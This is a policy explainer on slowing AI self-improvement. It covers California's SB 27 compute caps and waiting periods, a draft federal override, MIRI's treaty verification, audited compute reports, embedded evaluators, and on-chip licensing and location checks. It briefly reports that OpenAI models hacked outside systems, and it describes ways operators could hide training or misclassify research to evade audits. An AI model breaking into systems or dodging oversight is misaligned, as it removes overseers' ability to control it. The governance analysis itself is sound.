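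In July 2027 the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services would gain the power to limit the rate of progress in other ways or make companies devote a minimum share of compute to safety. According to The San Francisco Focal, the office could intervene after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control over their systems. Mowshowitz reads the bill as potentially allowing speed limits and even absolute limits on how capable models may become. On that reading, the office could stop research that the law was meant to slow.

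Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, either by asking a court to order a company to comply or by seeking civil fines. The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

The bill leaves three numbers blank: the research share, the length of the wait and the percentage of revenue. The percentage of revenue could make the fines trivial or enormous. A company already spending billions on research might pay a fine of $1 million a day, which comes to $365 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 1% of revenue would be $200 million a day.

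The legislature's work begins in earnest on 4 January, less than three months before the limits in SB 27 are due to start. Under California's constitution, an ordinary new law takes effect the following January at the earliest, but one passed as urgent, by two thirds of each house, can take effect at once. The bill's supporters will therefore need either a two-thirds majority in each house or a later starting date.

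### How much time a cap might buy

The AI Futures Project estimated that a 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. It defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Any such estimate depends on how much compute companies now use for research, how closely progress follows compute, and whether companies obey the cap.

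If a company uses 60% of its compute for research, a 15% cap cuts its research compute to a quarter of its previous level. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute will return to the old level after about 15 months, because 3^1.26 is roughly 4. It will then keep growing, but will stay 15 months behind where it would have been for as long as the cap lasts. If the company had been using only 30% for research, the lag would be about eight months. A cap set as a share of compute therefore delays growth in research without stopping it, and a one-year delay is plausible.

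The delay in actual progress could be shorter. Companies would drop their least useful experiments first, so cutting compute to a quarter should slow progress by less than a factor of four. They could also find ways to learn more from each experiment. But if AI is already speeding up the work, the delay could be longer, because slower progress now would also postpone better research tools.

Lifland and colleagues are more cautious about SB 27. They think it might gain a year or so, but they call that estimate "quite optimistic", and their analysis assumes that companies keep using models that have completed their waiting period. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its co-sponsors, but they have published a longer list of its faults than most opponents have.

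### Caps compared with waiting periods

Lifland and colleagues favour using both limits because they would work at different times. A research cap would slow companies immediately, because even human researchers need compute for their experiments. A waiting period would do little at first. If models improve slowly enough, a six-month-old model is nearly as useful for research as the newest one, and people can do the work it can't.

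The waiting period would matter more once AI did nearly all the research. If each model could then design and train a better one in three months, a company with no waiting period could go through four generations in a year. With a nine-month wait, each generation would take at least 12 months, so the company could manage only one. Older models could still make some improvements during the wait, but the newest could not immediately build its own successor. A research cap sets no minimum time between generations, so progress could speed up again if AI agents found ways to do research with much less compute.

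A waiting period also interferes less with a company's business. Customers and the company's safety researchers could use a new model at once, and the researchers would have some time to study it before anyone used it to build the next one. But safety research and ordinary research overlap. For example, making a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

A research cap restricts a company more, and it would affect companies unevenly. A company with many paying customers could use the other 85% of its chips profitably, while a research laboratory with no product would have to leave chips idle, rent them out or use them for safety work. The cap also gives companies a reason to buy more chips for serving customers, since each purchase raises the amount of research they may do. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports some of SB 27 but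 worries about its fractional caps. A fixed limit on research compute would avoid the incentive to buy more chips, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

### Weaknesses in SB 27

Lifland and colleagues are most worried about the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its AI research with a newly trained small model instead of waiting until a larger one is old enough to use. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for the small model to outperform any large model that is old enough.

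How serious this is depends on the length of the wait. For a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP to match an older one trained with 10^26, training has to become ten times as efficient, which takes from about seven months to just over two years, depending on the estimate of progress. On those figures, small models would not be very tempting with a three-month wait, but they might be with a year-long one. The time needed could be shorter, because progress may have sped up since researchers made these estimates and a small model can also learn from a large one's answers. Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption, and they say the bill would be weaker still if the exemption also let companies avoid the research cap.

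The definition of a "very large" developer has a similar gap. Only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a company that shifted its work to smaller models might fall below the threshold and escape the cap.

Some of the research could also move to other firms. SB 27 lets a company sell access to a new model immediately, and a start-up that buys access could use it for AI research with no waiting period and without its work counting toward the developer's cap. The company that built the model would then be one of the few not allowed to do research with it. Lifland and colleagues mainly fear that the results would reach the large developers. Extending the limits to customers would close this gap, but a law aimed at a handful of companies would then require someone to monitor thousands of customers.

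The bill also measures compute loosely, because it counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's chips do research with 16-bit numbers, and the other half serve customers with 4-bit numbers, which the same chips can process four times as fast. Research takes up 50% of the company's compute if the company counts chips, but only 20% if it counts raw operations. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to choose a favourable method, which is unfair to other companies and bad for enforcement. A standard conversion between number formats would help.

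The bill would not require independent verification of the monthly reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator could not audit the companies itself.

This delay looks worse if AI will soon take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, and his co-authors on the analysis expect one later in 2027. If they are right, the limits would start only just in time, and verification would begin after the event the limits were meant to delay. They also worry that the cap and the wait will be too mild once legislators set the numbers. If AI takes several more years to automate its own research, legislators will have time to fix the bill, but the cap would also have slowed a lot of useful work before the danger was near.

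### Speed limits and pauses

Some employees of AI companies support at least some of these limits. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports SB 27 and AB 1, based on what he has heard of them, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back them. Amodei had already accepted much of the principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that called for speed limits instead of a pause. He uses "waiting period" for the delay that Lifland and colleagues call a deployment lag.

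The difference between a speed limit and a pause is partly a matter of degree. A research cap of 40% might barely affect a company, while a cap of 1% would be close to a pause. The same goes for a wait of three months versus three years. Someone who agrees with Amodei's principle could support either a very mild SB 27 or a very strict one. The distinction is still useful because companies keep releasing better models for researchers to study under a speed limit, whereas a pause leaves researchers with the models they already have.

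Foreign competition is the obvious objection to both. MIRI estimated that a Chinese company could catch up in six months if American companies paused completely. If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese ones did not slow, catching up would take a year. If Chinese companies also slowed, to three quarters of their normal speed, it would take two years.

The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, but SB 27 may weaken that effect slightly. Because companies could sell new models during the waiting period, a foreign developer that obtained access could use them for AI research before their American makers could. A state law also can't bring China into an agreement. At best, it would give the federal government some time to negotiate one and an example to use in the negotiations.

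Karpf's complaint that companies should not write the rules for their own industry applies less to SB 27 than to Amodei's voluntary plan, because legislators and a state office would set the limits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also shown some willingness to confront the companies. In November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company lost control of its models and did not disclose the incident promptly. But developers would keep much of the control that Karpf wants to take from them as long as they choose how to measure their compute and nobody checks their measurements.

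Mowshowitz expects opponents to argue that such rules entrench the largest laboratories. He replies that the rules would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because only they would face meaningful restrictions. That is a fair answer for small companies that stay exempt, but it is less convincing for a growing research laboratory that passes the $1 billion mark before it has many customers, because the research cap would hurt it more than its established rivals.

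### The draft federal law

Congress could override the California bills. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling development. SB 27's research cap and waiting period and SB 11's moratorium all appear to be rules it would override. The override would not affect Khanna's ban, which would be federal law.

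If Congress passed the draft in the middle of 2027, states would be unable to enforce such limits until the middle of 2030. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. If so, the override would cover the whole period in which SB 27 was supposed to help, and the federal framework would need its own limits to replace SB 27. The new Congress does not meet until 3 January, so California could still act first.

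## How an authority would check compliance

SB 27 would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research, and MIRI's treaty would limit the size of each training run. To check either limit, an inspector has to start with the hardware, because neither number can be worked out from a finished model. The inspector needs to find out who made and bought the chips, where they are, how much they have run and what they ran. Governments already do some of the work of tracing chips' makers, buyers and locations to enforce export controls. Methods for checking how much the chips have run, and what they ran, are mostly proposals and experiments, although a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies.

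### Makers and buyers

Chips are easiest to track during production, because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and that only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, so monitoring these companies would not cover every chip.

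Under the treaty, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any plant they could not monitor. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a partial precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, large vehicles as they left. But a missile is easier to recognise than an AI chip, because inspectors can't tell what a chip can do by looking at it.

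Nobody keeps a complete register of this kind today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the partial records available to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Exporters tell the bureau how many chips they ship and to whom, but those filings add up shipments over the years and don't show what is in a building now. Data centres in one programme for approved buyers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require such logs. Chips also become harder to trace as they change hands. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others go through server builders, a few large distributors or many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is liable for a reseller's actions only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

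Exporters must find out who their customers are, and they must not ignore warning signs in a sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding software that searches company filings for hidden owners. These checks can prevent a bad sale, but they can't show what the buyer does afterwards.

Identity checks matter at least as much for cloud companies, since a developer can rent chips without owning any. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote in summer 2026, export rules still did not cover renting chips through the cloud. If that changes, a provider could compare each customer's declared purpose with its line of business and contact those whose rentals seem out of place, such as a small furniture company renting 5,000 chips. Auditors could also check how much capacity the provider had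 supplied to each customer.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these methods by how established they are and how well they work:

| Check | In use for chip exports? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | To some extent | Low |
| Inspecting data centres in person | Yes | High |
| Inspecting them by video | To some extent | Medium |
| Asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips | No | High |
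| Checking who the buyer is | Yes | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | To some extent | Low |
| Auditing the capacity that cloud companies supply | No | Medium |

They also give a high rating to checking a chip's location by how quickly it answers a signal, but nobody uses this for export control yet. In-person visits are therefore the only highly rated method in use, and they need a lot of staff. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to close the gap. They suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists.

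### Finding and counting the chips

During a visit, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with their records. This works well if many chips are missing. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre are missing, checking 300 will reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300), but if only 0.1% are missing, the chance drops to 26%.

Inspectors also have to know that the chips they see are real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of the missing servers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines run.

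MIRI's plan would make chips easier to count by gathering them together. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The rule would cover chips in the same building, and chips in different places that have fast links or work together. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of them, which they would update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 declared facilities, so the number of sites may be manageable.

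A register of declared sites is of little use if large undeclared ones exist. Scher and colleagues think the risk from undeclared sites depends on their size. They set a cap of 10^24 FLOP and calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach it, using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed. The other times in this table are scaled from that figure.

| Cluster size, in H100s | How easily an authority could find it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
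|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years |

The middle of the table is the worrying part, because a cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and could reach the cap in less than two weeks. The same cluster would matter far less under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which it would need about 32 years to reach.

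For these smaller clusters, Scher and colleagues would rely on domestic authorities, who can demand reports from owners, check sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. That should work fairly well in a country whose government wants to find the chips. But the United States and China would each suspect the other's government of hiding some, so each would keep using its own satellites and spies. Each could also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the other side may not have declared.

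### Telling what a chip is doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are running. MIRI's draft lists several possible methods. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the results. The treaty could also restrict the speed of the links between chips, because chips usually need to exchange far more data for a large training run than for answering questions. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

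Rerunning a job proves little unless inspectors know that the declared job is the one that ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enter or leave a cluster. The fingerprint is a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the data, so an operator could not easily substitute another job afterwards. The method provides evidence about known machines but does not address whether the operator has others elsewhere.

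Power is simpler to measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. An inspector could see from the electricity supply that something large was running, but a climate simulation can produce a similar reading. Software can distinguish AI training from other work fairly well when the data centre cooperates. As of April 2026, the paper found no systematic tests of such software against operators trying to disguise their work.

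Researchers have since started working on this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes physical readings that Nvidia chips already provide, feeds them to a classifier, and tests it against operators who try to deceive it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, and includes cases where an operator hides training among declared customer requests. This work is useful, but the measurements come from a single chip, and a treaty would need a method that works across whole data centres. MIRI's draft depends heavily on such methods because it lets people run old models but not train large new ones.

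Even a perfect test for training would not be enough to enforce SB 27. An AI agent looking for a better training method and an agent repairing a customer's website are both doing inference. An auditor can't distinguish them with a power meter and would need the company's own records.

### Audited compute reports

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish regular reports on how they use their compute, and outside auditors to verify those reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this could work.

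A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the log would also identify the person responsible, the code and the data, and link to any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the result. It would also include a transcript unless the company had agreed to keep none of the customer's data, which protects the customer but leaves auditors with less evidence.

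The company would then convert the hours into a common unit. If a chip is twice as fast as an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,000 H100-hours. MIRI's draft adjusts for different number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, so a chip that works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Dean and Larsen would require the company to publish its conversion ratios, whatever conversion it used.

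Next, people and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and estimate how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after a limit on capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer work that the company trains on | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
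| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

In the first column, 2 of the 66 percentage points are customer work that feeds back into training. "Everything else" is 4% for detecting misuse, 4% for research that doesn't improve capabilities, and 7% idle. The company in the second column does less than a third as much capability research, but most of the compute this frees goes to paying customers.

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities, weighted toward larger projects, so that readers could judge some of the classifications. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel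 with real penalties for false statements.

No company has to publish such a report today. SB 27 would require monthly reports, but they would not need outside verification until October 2028. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to hide or misclassify research. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even for such a company.

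Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit, and auditors could verify a moderate slowdown long before they could verify a near-stop. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might be using 26%, still far below 66%. But under a 5% cap, like the one Lifland and colleagues suggested, a company that reported 5% could be using 11%, more than double the limit.

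### Why limits on self-improvement need these records

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that checking a waiting period takes nearly the same records as checking a cap. Besides knowing when a company finished a model, the auditor has to show that none of the company's internal jobs uses it during the wait. The auditor must also separate internal use from customers' use, and make sure that research done through a customer's account does not get back to the company. This requires accounting for all of the company's compute, because the forbidden work could be running on chips that nobody is watching.

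The same applies to rules that never mention compute. Suppose a law lets a company keep training as long as it monitors its models properly. If the company doesn't, it must stop training, and someone has to verify that it has stopped in every data centre. Lifland thinks almost any limit short of switching off the chips has this problem.

Lifland also explains why records of large training runs would not be enough. If a law delays the runs but lets research continue, companies will accumulate better methods. They could use them all at once when the delay ends, or a foreign competitor could steal them first. To prevent this, a limit has to cover the small experiments in which researchers develop the methods, and those are much harder to recognise than one enormous run.

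Sorting experiments takes judgement. Dean and Larsen count a project as capability research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer, though they admit they can't give a crisp definition. This broad rule makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety work, but a safety team teaching a model to follow instructions would probably have to compete for the same 20% of compute as teams trying to make the model smarter. A narrower rule would protect that team but give the company more room to relabel its other projects. Under either rule, the auditor has to understand the research well enough to disagree with the researchers about how to classify it.

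### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor with an employee's access can ask the person who started a computing job what it was for. Amodei's plan for pacing AI began with access of this kind, and Anthropic described its first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, have access much like employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

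OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays could matter a good deal because findings about frontier companies go out of date quickly.

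A bank can't turn its examiners away, but these evaluators are there because the companies invited them. METR also has to stay on good terms with two competitors at once. This doesn't make its reports untrustworthy, but it is the situation Karpf had in mind when warning that companies would capture their evaluators. The evaluators in California's AB 1 would have a firmer position because the state would assign them.

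The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Meta and xAI signed along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, asks for outside checks at all the companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
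2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties for now, but it leaves open turning its measures into law. It sets no limit on compute or self-improvement that an auditor could check, and the auditors report to the company's own board. A diligent board committee could still make a real difference, since managers sometimes ignore their own staff. Basu relates that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

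### Whistleblowers and undeclared sites

Employees who give such warnings need another place to report them. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect AI workers nationally. MIRI's treaty would offer incentives as well as protection, and its technical body would run the reporting channels.

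Whistleblowers can reveal undeclared sites, which most of the other checks miss. Evaluators can examine only companies that let them in, auditors can examine only logs from machines the company has disclosed, and sensors have to be attached to known chips. A big secret project needs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers and intelligence work to make large violations risky.

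These methods work much less well for small groups. They all take advantage of the fact that chips in a declared data centre stay in one place, draw a lot of power and have an owner who responds to the authority. MIRI's treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared sites, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody starts combining them. A small group with a rack of chips in a garage would keep no audited logs and admit no evaluators, and it might have no employees to report it.

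## Controls built into AI chips

A control built into a chip would go wherever the chip went, unlike an inspector or an auditor. It could report the chip's identity and location, measure how much computation the chip does, or stop the chip from working without permission. Researchers call these functions on-chip controls or hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Most of the current idea comes from two reports published in January 2024. One of them, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that operates it, was genuine and up to date. It would also check for a licence where the rules required one. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating, so owners would have to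 install security patches to keep their chips running. CNAS thought leading chip companies could build this in 18 months to four years, and expected protection against tampering to be the hardest part.

Ten days later the research institute RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a study of features that might let companies export chips they otherwise could not. The abstract, reprinted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two ways to limit what buyers do with American-designed chips: a licence that expires and a restriction on which chips can exchange data quickly. After a workshop with hardware security specialists, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed both further in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

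### Proving identity and software

All these controls depend on digital signatures, which use a pair of numbers called keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

In secure boot, a common feature of phones and computers, the manufacturer signs the firmware with its own key, and the chip checks the signature each time it starts. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the chip doesn't start.

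Attestation gives an outsider similar assurance. A regulator sends the chip a random number. The chip calculates a short code from its firmware and signs the code and the number together with a private key the manufacturer built in. The regulator checks the signature and compares the code with the one for approved firmware. If either check fails or the chip doesn't respond, the regulator knows something is wrong, but the chip keeps running unless another control stops it.

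Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot, attestation and a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A developer could use this environment to show that a training run stayed below a threshold, or included a required safety test, without revealing the model. But a frontier run uses thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the present technology better suited to tasks on a single chip. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment for ordinary processors. Controls on AI chips may also have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, which most chip security is not designed to do because it protects the owner from outsiders.

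### Reporting location

To check where a chip is, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Because nothing travels faster than light,

distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

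A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the timing can't rule out a forbidden location, the regulator should assume the chip is there. Using several servers can narrow down the location, but this relies on an assumption about how fast signals usually travel, and an unusually direct connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. The regulator would investigate a suspicious result, or a stricter system could lock the chip. The chip's private key must stay secret from its owner, since another machine with a copy could answer from an approved address.

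Estimates of the cost differ. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that setting up a software system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Georgetown University's CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would add physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET thinks location checks would help enforce export controls, but that people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. It proposes that a certified third party run the servers so that chip companies would not be checking their own customers.

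Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated installations. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* replies that timing checks have already worked in demonstrations on H100s. These demonstrations are good evidence that the method works, but not that it would work for millions of chips, some of them in data centres that their owners deliberately keep off the internet.

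### Counting operations

A chip that counts its own operations could help enforce a compute threshold or cap. H100s already have counters for operations, memory transfers, data sent to other chips, and power. A chip built for regulation would sign its totals with its private key and send them to an auditor, who would check the signature with the public key. If a report was missing or had a bad signature, the auditor would know to investigate, but would not know how much work the chip had done.

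*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- **Many small blocks.** James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute would spread about 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. They would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would have no single protective barrier around them.
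- **A guarantee processor.** A second processor, in the same sealed enclosure as the AI chip, would monitor everything going in and out. This is easier to protect physically, but it might slow the chip down, and one successful attack could defeat it.
- **The existing counters.** These would cost least and are the weakest option, because engineers designed them for finding faults and people can reach them through the firmware.

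Petrie favours counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. But the clock also ticks while a chip waits for data, so the count can overstate the work done.

A count for each chip also doesn't give the total for a training run. The auditor has to know which chips were used for the run and when, since the same chips can also be used to serve customers. An auditor can therefore use a meter to catch a company that understates how much its chips have run, but still needs the company's records to decide which limit applies.

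### Running only with a licence

A chip's licence would be a small file containing its device number, a serial number and an allowance of work. The issuer, perhaps a regulator, would sign the file with a private key. The chip would check the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change, then deduct its work from the allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. In RAND's version, it would slow to 1% of its normal performance.

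Each part of the file prevents a simple kind of cheating. The signature prevents forged licences, and the device number stops an owner from using one licence on several chips. The chip also rejects any serial number that is not higher than the last one it accepted, so nobody can use a licence twice. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra features on processors they own.

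A licence for 10^21 operations would last an H100 about a month at 40% of its top speed. A thousand chips with one such licence each could reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, so the issuer would have to track how many licences each developer requested. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose pausing AI development by refusing renewals. With month-long licences, the pause could take a month to have its full effect. Shorter licences would speed up the pause but require more renewals. Even with monthly renewal, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 3,300 new licences a day.

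Wrongly stopping chips would also be expensive, because one stopped chip can hold up the others in a training run. If a faulty control stopped each chip only once in a hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about 1,000 stoppages a year, or nearly three a day.

### Restricting links between chips

Large training runs usually need chips to exchange data very quickly. RAND's second mechanism, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at that speed only with the other chips in its group. One proposal would limit communication outside the group to less than a gigabyte a second. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect. Each chip would check the signed identities of the chips it connects to and accept no more than the permitted number, which only a regulator's key could raise. If a check failed, the chip would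 cut or slow the connection.

Encrypting the links between chips would have the commercial benefit of making a model's weights harder to steal in transit. But a fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain, because chips in large clusters break fairly often and an engineer would need permission to add a replacement.

The bigger problem is that training depends less on fast links than it used to. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Nobody knows whether this approach can keep up with frontier training, but limits on links would probably become less effective as it improved. Licences and location checks would be less affected, because they apply to each chip separately.

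### Which controls are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of published work that did not test any devices, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness in April 2026. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. Some mechanisms appear more than once because an easy version is much closer to ready than a secure one.

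| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage and billing records; classifying workloads; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; compute licensing through reports |
| Near-term | Classifying workloads when operators may cheat; identity checks on customers; location checks by software; chip registers | Attestation with commercial chips | Limits on cluster networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
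| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of how a model was trained; claims from a guarantee processor; attestation that resists determined attackers | Off-switches in hardware; disabling chips remotely; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' keys | Limits on links built into chips; disabling chips remotely, for political reasons |

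The mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly in the bottom half of the table. Two rivals who don't trust each other would want chips that count operations, proof of how each model was trained, and enforcement that neither side can switch off. Today they would have to rely mostly on inspection, paperwork and export controls.

The review cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, metering would therefore be widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. If Kokotajlo is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, an agreement would have to rely on cruder methods. The research looks more worthwhile if AI develops more slowly, but the plan depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, which may not last.

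### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering only one of these controls, location verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify that the advanced chips they export have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

By December the bill was part of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days. Support had grown after Nvidia's chief executive,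 Jensen Huang, testified about the diversion of chips to China.

The version of the Chip Security Act approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which need not be inside the chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site or timed signals would qualify. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic audits let owners move chips beforehand, and that the deadlines are too long. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

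Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the slogan and replies that the bill explicitly forbids all three. But the clause it cites only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This keeps the bill from becoming a licensing scheme, but it doesn't stop another law from creating one.

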